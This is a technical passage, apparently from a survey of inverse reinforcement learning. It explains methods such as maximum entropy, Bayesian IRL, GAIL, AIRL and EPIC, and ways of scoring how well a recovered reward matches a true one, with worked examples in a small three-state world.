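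This method maximises the entropy of the distribution over trajectories. This selects one pattern of behaviour, and the reward follows from the exponential formula. If two sets of weights give every trajectory the same probability, the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

The formula works well when the expert behaves that way. For the noisy expert in the three-state world, with one feature for each state entered, the fitted weights are the logarithms of the frequencies with which it enters A, B and C, plus any constant. A suitable constant gives the true reward (1, 0.5, 0). No finite weights fit the perfect expert, because the formula always gives B and C some probability. The weights for B and C keep falling relative to A's until the user stops the algorithm or a penalty stops the fall.

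When transitions are random, the exact distribution is usually too hard to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(θ·f_ζ) by the transition probabilities, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. This makes an action's probability proportional to the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow it. Suppose one action leads to a total reward of 3 for certain and another to 0 or 4 with equal chances. The exponentials average 20.1 for the safe action and 27.8 for the gamble, so the model gives the gamble a higher probability, although its average reward is only 2. Weights fitted to a sensible expert have to compensate for this error.

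Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, measures the randomness of each action given the current state. It leads to the entropy-regularised expert described in the first section, who doesn't take such gambles.

The 2008 paper tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the reward had 22 features, such as road type and sharp turns. Routes predicted from the recovered reward shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward, so the test measured how well the method predicted their behaviour.

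The paper also shows how much the inferred reward depends on the assumed model of behaviour. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model predicts that a third of drivers will take each route. A Boltzmann-rational driver treats the first fork as a choice between two equally good options, so half the drivers would take the separate route and a quarter would take each of the others. If a third of drivers do take each route, an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational drivers with β = 1 will wrongly conclude that the shared road is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than the other road at the fork.

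### A prior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir return a probability distribution over rewards, so the choice of a single reward becomes a separate step. The user supplies a prior P(R), which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood P(D|R) comes from the Boltzmann-rational model, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R).

If R₁ and R₂ make the expert's behaviour equally likely, the likelihoods cancel in the ratio, and

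P(R₁|D) / P(R₂|D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

More demonstrations never change this ratio. One such pair is the true reward in the three-state world and its shaped version from the previous section, which gives 5 for entering B from A or C. Under a uniform prior between −5 and 5 on the reward for each move, the two remain equally probable. Under independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true reward is more than 10¹⁹ times as probable, only because its values are closer to zero overall. For the same reason, subtracting 0.5 from the true reward for every move gives a reward about three times as probable as the true one.

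A good prior can include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior when a few states are goals and the rest have little reward. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar states, such as those that differ only in whether a door is locked after the player already has the treasure.

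They also show that maximum margin is a special case. When the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's entire policy, Ng and Russell's maximum margin algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The logarithm of a Laplacian density falls in proportion to |R(s)|, and the penalty in the margin objective has the same form.

Ramachandran and Amir get a single reward by taking the mean of the distribution over rewards. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the distribution equals its value under the mean reward. The best policy for the mean reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

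Choi and Kim object in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the mean reward may not fit the expert's behaviour. In their example, five states form a chain with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always takes the first action, but an agent that starts at the left end and follows the best policy for the mean reward stays there. The best policy for the most probable reward matches the expert's, so they recommend using that reward instead.

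This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's result. The rewards that fit a perfect expert form a cone, and any average of them is also in the cone. The mean falls outside it because the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes and therefore gives some probability to rewards under which the expert was wrong. That is sensible if the expert does make mistakes, but the expert in the chain made none.

Calculating the distribution takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward requires solving for Q*. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduces the computation per step and extends this kind of sampling to continuous spaces. Even with a faster sampler, the relative probability of two rewards with equal likelihood still depends only on their priors.

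### Imitation without a reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a reward. They worked out which policy results from running maximum causal entropy IRL and then optimising the reward it finds. If the reward can be any function of state and action, and the method doesn't penalise some rewards more than others, that policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

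The recovered reward is a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint that the learner visit a state-action pair as often as the expert does. Adding a preference among rewards relaxes these constraints. For example, if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the objective becomes the distance between the learner's feature counts and the expert's, which Abbeel and Ng minimise.

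Exact matching isn't practical with a small set of demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair that the recordings happen to omit. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, replaces it with a contest. A discriminator D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert, and the learner's reward is −log D(s,a), which is high where it passes for the expert. The two take turns improving. If ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, the best discriminator is

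D(s,a) = ρ_π(s,a) / (ρ_π(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a)).

With this discriminator, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. Once they match, D is 1/2 everywhere, so the reward is the same for every action, and a new agent that optimised it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

Before that point, the reward reflects how the learner differs from the expert rather than what the expert wants. Suppose the discriminator sees only which state the agent enters, and we again use the noisy expert as the model. If the learner goes to A 70 per cent of the time and to B and C 15 per cent each, its reward is 0.54 for A, 1.11 for B and 0.81 for C. Although the expert likes A best, A has the lowest reward because the learner goes there more often than the expert does.

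Ho and Ermon tested how well GAIL imitates an expert on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and on a simulated humanoid it equalled the expert with every size of dataset they tried. Matching the expert's occupancy measure also guarantees the expert's return under any reward that depends on state and action. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on multi-agent imitation, still presents GAIL as occupancy matching.

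### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL, or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, keeps GAIL's contest but changes the discriminator so that a reward survives it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let D be the probability that a step came from the expert, and gave it the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2. But now this means that exp(f) = π_E(a|s), so f isn't constant. It is the logarithm of the expert's policy.

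That logarithm depends on the original dynamics, as the first section showed. Fu and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that one can picture as a hall with two buttons. The first button leads to a room where the agent gets 1 on leaving, and the second leads to a room where it gets −1. Both rooms lead back to the hall. A reward of 1 for pressing the first button and −1 for pressing the second fits the same behaviour. If someone swaps the wiring, an agent with this second reward keeps pressing the first button and ending up in the room where it used to get −1 on leaving.

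To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. The paper shows that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected. The result also assumes an entropy-regularised expert and training that reaches the optimum.

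The proof is short. In a deterministic environment, with α = 1, the logarithm of the expert's policy is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where r is the true reward and V is the expert's soft value function. Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left side depends only on s, so if the agent can move from s to either of two states, V − h must be the same in both. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and also count states as linked if a chain of links joins them. Their decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. V − h is then the same everywhere, so h equals V and g equals r, each up to a constant.

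The three-state world meets this condition because every state leads to all three. The building in the previous section doesn't, because every move there goes from a corridor to a room or back. Rooms are therefore linked only to rooms and corridors only to corridors, so V − h can have one value in rooms and another in corridors. AIRL could then overrate every room, underrate every corridor and still fit the expert perfectly. One way to meet the condition is to let the agent stay where it is.

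Fu and colleagues also state a broader theorem, without requiring determinism, that a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it fits the expert in one environment that meets the decomposability condition. This is wrong for random environments. They prove that the *expected* potential of the next state is the same for every action, then wrongly conclude that the potential itself is the same in every next state. Kim and colleagues' random world is a counterexample because all its states are linked, yet any state reward fits the expert.

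The right replacement is Kang's condition that only a constant potential has the same expected next value for every action. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies AIRL with random matrix theory, summarises the original result as recovering the true reward up to a constant when that reward depends only on the state. This recovery depends just as much on the conditions on the dynamics.

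Random environments often meet Kang's condition. With 16 states and 4 actions, a potential has 16 values, and keeping its expected value equal across actions imposes 48 equations, which normally only a constant potential satisfies. Fu and colleagues ran AIRL on environments of this size with randomly drawn transitions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new transitions. AIRL recovered a shaped reward when the reward could also depend on the action, and the resulting policy did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new transitions.

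This experiment tests the reward itself, as do the paper's transfer tasks. In one of them, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to run after losing the use of two legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy. AIRL's reward had clearly captured the goal of moving forward, but the policy trained on it achieved less than half the score possible with the true reward.

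Even when the conditions hold, a learned reward can be hard to optimise from scratch. Fu and colleagues note that IRL methods tend to learn rewards that guide the current policy but lose the signal that guided earlier ones. They therefore trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

Restricting the reward to states makes it transferable but may worsen imitation in the original environment. In the unchanged Half-Cheetah task, AIRL with an unrestricted reward scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811, but the state-only version scored 892. The gap may arise because a state-only reward can't penalize effort. Someone using AIRL therefore has to decide in advance whether the expert's reward depends on its actions.

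### What recent work tests

Recent papers differ in whether they test the recovered reward or only the behaviour it produces. The Google Maps project judged its reward by the recommended routes, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure errors by the fit to the data, so both test only behaviour. Villin and colleagues test the reward itself by measuring its loss in other environments.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) is also about using a recovered reward in a new environment. It lists five common behavioural models, from perfect optimality to doing the best possible under constraints. Matching the expert in the original environment doesn't show that the chosen behavioural model was right, because the method selects its reward to reproduce that behaviour.

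The same problem arises when the goal is to learn the reward itself. *ARM-IRL* (2025) uses IRL to construct a measure of resilience, and repeats AIRL's argument that state-only rewards are easier to interpret and transfer. A successful policy would be weak evidence that such a measure is correct. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, AIRL with an unrestricted reward performed about as well as GAIL, which does not produce a usable reward.

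### What the data decide

| Method | What the data determine | What determines the rest of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | which rewards make the expert optimal | the bound, the penalty and the preference for wide margins |
| Feature matching | the feature counts | the choice of features and the initial policy |
| Maximum entropy | the feature counts | the choice of features and the exponential formula |
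| Bayesian IRL | the relative likelihood of different rewards | the prior |
| GAIL | the occupancy measure | nothing, as the final reward is constant |
| AIRL | the logarithm of the expert's policy | the assumption that the reward depends only on the state |

Choi and Kim's experiments show how much the rule can contribute. They gave several methods ten trajectories from an optimal expert in a 24-by-24 grid, where the true reward had 36 weights. With a Boltzmann likelihood and a uniform prior, the most probable reward was 4.45 away from the true weights, and the value of its policy was 0.13 below the expert's. They then replaced the uniform prior with the Gaussian from which they had drawn the true weights. The error in the weights dropped to 0.83, while the shortfall in value rose slightly to 0.16. The demonstrations and the likelihood were the same in both runs, so the whole improvement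 in the reward came from using the true prior, which is not available outside a simulation.

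## Scoring a recovered reward by trajectories, values or parameters

The true prior improved only one of Choi and Kim's two scores. Researchers use several other scores, and each misses some kind of error. Most require the true reward, so researchers compute them in simulations with an artificial expert whose reward they wrote.

### Comparing the numbers

The most direct score treats each reward as a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. Ramachandran and Amir call this the reward loss, ‖R − R̂‖, where R̂ is the recovered reward. In the three-state world each list has nine entries, one for each move, and the root-mean-square difference is

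d(R, R̂) = √[(1/9) Σ (R(s,a,s') − R̂(s,a,s'))²].

Take two candidates for R̂. One is the learned reward from the first section, which swaps the values of B and C. The other is the true reward with potential shaping, where Φ is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| from B | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| from C | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |

The shaped reward has the same best policies as the true reward under any dynamics, but differs from it by 0.9 on two moves, by −1 on two more and by −0.1 on staying in B. The squares add up to 3.63, so the distance is √(3.63/9) = 0.635. The swapped reward is off by 0.5 on six moves, for a distance of √(1.5/9) = 0.408. The norm therefore puts the harmful swapped reward closer to the true reward than the harmless shaped one. With Φ(B) = 10, the shaped reward would be ten times as far away. Doubling the true reward, which is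 also harmless, gives a distance of 0.645, and so does replacing it with zero everywhere.

Choi and Kim found the same reversal in a standard test problem. An agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other and −1 for listening for the tiger. Lowering the reward for opening the safe door to 5.68 gives a reward function 6.10 away from the true one but leaves the best policy unchanged. Raising the reward for listening to 3.05 gives a reward function only 5.73 away, but its best policy is worth 1.02 under the true reward, compared with 1.93 for the expert's.

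Arora and Doshi conclude that a direct comparison of rewards "is not useful". Changes such as positive rescaling alter a reward's values without affecting the behaviour it produces. Two rewards that agree almost everywhere can also produce very different behaviour because of the few entries where they differ.

Versions of the norm are still in use. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a squared reward error, Σ ρ(s,a)(R̂(s,a) − R(s,a))², where ρ is the weight on each state-action pair. This makes sense if something else, such as an anchor action, has already fixed the shaping and the scale. The error also depends on the choice of ρ. If ρ is the perfect expert's occupancy measure, the swapped reward has an error of 0, because the expert never enters B or C.

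In robotics it is common to compare feature weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review the scores used in human-robot interaction, including the mean squared error of the weights and their alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the true weights w and the estimate w':

w·w' / (‖w‖ ‖w'‖).

Rescaling a reward doesn't change its alignment with the true reward, but adding a constant can. With one feature for each state entered, the swapped reward has an alignment of 0.8 with the true reward, while subtracting 0.5 from the true reward in every state gives a reward with an alignment of only 0.63.

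Wilde and Alonso-Mora give an example without shaping or constants. A robot vehicle trades off the length of its path against the jerkiness of the ride, and the user's true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98. For one goal, the first estimate leads to a loss of 0.08 in reward and the second to a loss of 0.52. For another, the first leads to a loss of 0.17 and the second to none. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any alignment below 1, the loss has no upper limit.

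They also simulated three robot tasks, where the correlation between alignment and the reward earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The low correlation may overstate the problem, since they drew the estimates at random and most were probably worse than a working algorithm would produce. But in some of the navigation problems, even estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the available reward, on a normalised scale.

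### Comparing behaviour

If comparing the rewards numerically is misleading, one could compare the agents' behaviour. Arora and Doshi define learned behaviour accuracy as the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs (s,a) for which the policy from the recovered reward also chooses a in s. A similar measure is the percentage of all states in which the expert's policy and the learned policy agree.

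Both treat every state as equally important. Suppose an agent in the three-state world starts in A. A policy that goes to A from B and C, but to C from A, agrees with the expert in two of the three states and has a return of 4.74. A policy that always stays where it is agrees with the expert only in A, but its return is 10, the same as the expert's. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses the share of matching states but warns that a wrong action in a critical part of a problem can be disastrous.

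Trajectory divergences compare the probabilities of whole trajectories. Let p(τ) be the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ, and q(τ) the probability that the policy from the recovered reward does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of trajectories are

KL = Σ p(τ) log[p(τ)/q(τ)] and H² = Σ (√p(τ) − √q(τ))².

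Both are 0 when the two policies produce the same trajectories equally often. H² is never more than 2, while KL can be infinite.

How well a divergence detects a wrong reward depends on how many mistakes the expert makes. For the noisy expert with β = 1, the swapped reward adds 0.06 to the KL divergence per move, or 6 over 100 moves. With β = 20, it adds 0.045 over 100 moves. The reward is equally wrong in both cases, but the better expert hardly ever enters B or C.

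The weight error that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use has the same limitation, although it is computed from the reward parameters. For true weights θ and estimated weights θ̂, it is (θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that the algorithm minimises. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, this error and the two divergences are equal up to constant factors, so the error also measures behaviour in the original environment.

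### Comparing values

Arora and Doshi recommend comparing values, since a mistake then counts for as much as it costs. The inverse learning error is

ILE = ‖V^{π_E} − V^{π̂}‖,

where π_E is the expert's policy, π̂ is the optimal policy for the recovered reward, and both values come from the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) credits this score to Choi and Kim, although Ramachandran and Amir's "policy loss" of 2007 has almost the same form. If two policies choose different actions but are both optimal, the ILE is 0, as it should be.

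When comparing policies by value, it's important to use the true reward. In one of Choi and Kim's tests, a simulated rover had to collect valuable rocks. The rover's policy was exactly as good as the expert's under the recovered reward, but under the true reward its value was 13.42 lower than the expert's 21.11. The recovered reward made the expert's policy optimal, but it also made this much worse policy optimal.

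The ILE can still miss a wrong reward, because it applies only to the environment in which one computes it. For the two candidates from above:

| Score | Shaped reward | Swapped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square difference | 0.635 | 0.408 |
| States with the expert's action | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ILE with A present | 0 | 0 |
| ILE in each state with A removed | 0 | 5 |

Only the last row identifies the harmful reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove a general version of this for the relative reward, which is the true reward the robot earns divided by the most it could have earned. However close the relative reward is to 1 in training, it can be arbitrarily close to 0 in some test problems. In their simulations, the correlation between training and test scores averaged 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving, but 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks, so how well a value score in training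 predicts the score in testing depends a lot on the task.

The natural remedy is to compute values in more than one environment, as Villin and colleagues do. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports regret in a target environment. Such tests don't measure how the recovered reward performs in environments they leave out.

### Training a new policy

In small environments, researchers can compute π̂ exactly. In larger ones, they have to train a policy on the recovered reward, then measure its return under the true reward or watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point out that it takes a lot of computation and can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

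A false negative occurs when the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. The shaped reward in the table above is as good as the true one, but an algorithm that looks only one step ahead would go to B from A or C, since 1.4 is more than 1, and then stay there, since 0.4 is more than 0. Its true return would be 5 out of a possible 10, and someone who saw only this result might reject the reward.

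A false positive occurs when a wrong reward produces the right path, as the swapped one does while A is available. Gleave and colleagues give a second example, in which the set of reachable states doesn't change. Two rewards for a three-by-three grid have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policies differ, because one of the rewards includes a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. Under that reward, the agent does better by taking a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, away from the cliff. The two rewards would look equivalent in a test without slipping.

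False positives are especially likely when the policy being tested is the one the algorithm trained alongside the reward. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL on a task where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. AIRL's own policy had a return of −5.43 with a state-only reward and −5.05 with an unrestricted one, about the same as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on AIRL's finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

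McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), for rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories. In a simulated running task, they varied how much training the original policy received between rounds of comparisons. More training improved the original policy but made new policies worse. They suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good trajectories to compare, so the reward model gets little data on how to get from bad behaviour to good.

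This result alone could be a false negative, since the new policies may have trained badly. McKinney and colleagues' second experiment is less open to this objection because they computed the best policy for the learned reward directly. The world had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. Some of the new policies earned almost nothing. The original policy had rarely visited the outer room, and the learned reward contained spuriously high values there. Averaging five reward models removed the failures without noticeably changing the original policy's performance, so testing only the original policy would have shown almost no difference between the designs with and without averaging.

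Despite its faults, training a new policy is a good way to find places that the reward overrates, because optimisation steers the policy towards them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was identical to the true one except near one spot that neither random exploration nor the expert often visited, where it was higher than at the goal. A policy trained on this reward scored −30.4.

### Comparing rankings of trajectories

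Outside simulations, nobody has the true reward to compute these values with. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's preferences instead. The person compares pairs of trajectories, and their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how often the reward gives the higher return to the one that the person prefers:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

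P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their example, a car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, though most people would rather stay parked. The reward matches most people's preferences on five of the six pairs among these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

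Rescaling the reward never changes the coefficient. Shaping lowers each return by Φ of the first state, so it leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the two trajectories in a pair have the same start state, or the same distribution of start states. In the three-state world, going from B to A and staying there has a true return of 10, and going from A to B and back to A for good has a true return of 9.5. Shaping changes these returns to 9 and 9.5, which reverses the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this start-state condition is necessary and sufficient for infinitely long trajectories. In short clips, the return also depends on Φ of the last state, so the end states can matter too.

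The coefficient measures agreement only on the trajectories the person compared. Suppose the three trajectories are staying in A, moving from A to B and staying there, and moving from A to C and staying there. The swapped reward gets two of the three pairs right and scores 0.33. If the person compares only the first trajectory with each of the others, the swapped reward scores 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using a varied set of trajectories, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

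Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world. They picked the reward that trained the better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. But the ranking in this study came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained none of the errors a person might make.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used one author's preferences between the clips in 148 pairs of videos of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of the lander's reward. Agents trained on the rewards of the six who saw the coefficient reached the landing pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five who saw only the returns. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very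 uncertain. The researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In three standard tasks, these did at least as well as models trained with the usual loss. Reward models trained this way need to be tested on comparisons that were not used in training.

### What a better measure needs

Gleave and colleagues argue that rewards can be compared directly, but that the plain norm is the wrong distance to use. The distance should be 0 between rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and above 0 for the swapped reward. It should also be a pseudometric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and that going through a third reward is never shorter than going directly. An ordinary metric would not work, because it can't give two different rewards a distance of 0.

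EPIC is a distance between reward functions designed to take little computation and require no policy training. It is also meant to depend little on the coverage distribution, which is the distribution of transitions used to compare the rewards. The distance should predict how well policies trained on the recovered reward will perform, including in untested environments.

The last requirement is the hardest to guarantee. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) also holds that a small distance should mean a small loss when someone plans with the recovered reward. It proves this for a distance measured along a near-optimal policy, but only under an extra condition, monotonicity, which it compares to the pessimism that offline reinforcement learning needs about poorly known actions. A small distance along the expert's path isn't enough by itself.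 In the three-state world, a reward that is correct for A and B but gives 2 for entering C has a distance of 0 along that path, yet an agent that plans with it goes to C forever and gets a true return of 0.

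## EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It first converts each reward into a standard form that doesn't depend on how much shaping the original contains. It then measures how closely the two forms correlate over a chosen set of transitions.

### Removing the shaping

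Gleave and colleagues call the standard version the canonically shaped reward:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γE[R(s',U,X')] − E[R(s,U,X')] − γE[R(X,U,X')].

Here X and X' are random states and U is a random action, all drawn independently. The user chooses one distribution for both states and another for the action.

The term E[R(s,U,X')], or M(s) for short, is the average reward for a transition from s with a random action and next state. The formula adds γM(s') − M(s) to the original reward and subtracts a constant. This is a form of potential shaping, so the canonical reward has the same optimal policies as the original.

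To see why any earlier shaping disappears, replace R with R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and track what happens to each term:

| Term | Change |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s',U,X')] | γ²E[Φ(X')] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s,U,X')] | −γE[Φ(X')] + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(X,U,X')] | −γ²E[Φ(X')] + γE[Φ(X)] |

γΦ(s'), Φ(s) and γ²E[Φ(X')] each appear twice with opposite signs. That leaves γE[Φ(X)] − γE[Φ(X')], which is 0 because X and X' have the same distribution.

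Take the shaped reward from the previous section, with a potential of 1 in B, and choose states uniformly. Moving from A to B earns 1.4. The average reward is 0.8 for leaving A, −0.2 for leaving B and 0.467 over all nine moves, so the canonical reward for this move is

1.4 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.467 = 0.

The true reward averages 0.5 from every state, so its canonical reward for the same move is 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0. The two canonical rewards also agree on the other eight moves. Both are 0.5 for entering A, 0 for entering B and −0.5 for entering C.

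For the true reward, the conversion only subtracted the mean. This happens whenever a reward depends only on the next state, because M is then the same everywhere. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to score reward models built on CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text.

Since X' doesn't depend on the action, the formula includes rewards for transitions that the dynamics may not allow. Gleave and colleagues include these on purpose, because they may be possible in another environment. This also means that EPIC can be computed without knowing the dynamics, but it leaves S'-redistribution in place. EPIC can therefore count the second section's two rewards for an unreliable action as different, although they lead to the same behaviour under the original dynamics.

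### Correlating what is left

The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so differences of scale don't affect the distance. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, 1 for exact opposites and 0.71 for rewards with no correlation.

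For the reward that swaps B and C, the canonical values are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. If all nine moves count equally, the average product with the true canonical reward is 0.25/3. The average square of each is 0.5/3. The correlation is therefore 0.5, and so is the distance. Other rewards for the same world come out as follows:

| Reward for entering A, B and C | Relation to the true reward | EPIC distance |
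|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0, plus any shaping | equivalent | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | doubled | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | correct about A, indifferent between B and C | 0.26 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | B and C swapped | 0.5 |
| 1, −1,000, 0.99 | same best policy while A is there | 0.71 |
| −1, −0.5, 0 | reversed | 1 |

Unlike the plain norm, EPIC correctly puts the harmless shaped reward closer than the swapped one. It also separates the two rewards that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm could return for this world, giving them distances of 0 and 0.5. The all-zero reward has no EPIC distance, because correlation with a constant is undefined.

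Values in between are harder to interpret. Rewards of 1, 0.01 and 0 for A, B and C give a distance of 0.255, and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.01 give 0.263. If A disappears, an agent maximising the first set goes to B and loses nothing, while an agent maximising the second goes to C and loses 5, all it could have earned.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality, which is useful when the true reward is hard to query. A benchmark's designers can query it enough times to fit a proxy reward within ε of it. The distance from any learned reward to the true reward is then at most its distance to the proxy plus ε. When nobody has the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering rewards learned with different techniques or data, on the grounds that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. This is weak evidence if the methods share a limitation. Several algorithms that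 learn from the perfect expert's behaviour in the three-state world all lack evidence about B and C, and they may agree only because they fill the gap with the same rule.

### The choice of transitions

The coverage distribution is the distribution of transitions over which EPIC takes the correlation. The distances in the table above assume that every move counts equally. If the transitions come from an expert instead, the distance of the swapped reward depends on how often the expert makes mistakes:

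| Coverage distribution | Distance of the swapped reward |
|---|---|
| all nine moves equally | 0.5 |
| moves of the noisy expert, β = 1 | 0.42 |
| moves of the nearly perfect expert, β = 20 | 0.005 |

The nearly perfect expert almost never moves into C. Both rewards are lower for B than for A, so they rise and fall together on the remaining moves, and the harmful reward looks almost perfect.

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, both in general and for the distributions of X, X' and U in the canonical reward. An error in the reward of one transition changes the potential that the formula adds, and the change grows with how often those distributions sample that transition. Spreading them widely therefore limits the effect of any single error.

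In large environments, EPIC is estimated from two batches of samples. One comes from the coverage distribution, and the other supplies the random states and actions for the averages. With 4,096 samples in each batch, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken over four hours.

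### A bound on regret

The main theoretical result about EPIC concerns an agent that optimises a learned reward R̂ when the true reward is R. In an environment with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D_EPIC(R,R̂) / (1 − γ).

| Quantity | Meaning | Swapped reward, uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|
| regret | true return lost by following the best policy for R̂ and not the best policy for R | 0 with A, 5 without |
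| D_EPIC | distance between R and R̂ | 0.5 |
| ‖R‖₂ | root-mean-square true reward over the coverage distribution | 0.645 |
| 1/(1 − γ) | sum of the discount weights | 10 |
| K | how many times more often either policy may make a transition than the coverage distribution does | 9 |

K has to be large enough for every transition at every time step. Here K is 9 because each move has probability 1/9 under uniform coverage, and a policy can make a particular move with probability 1.

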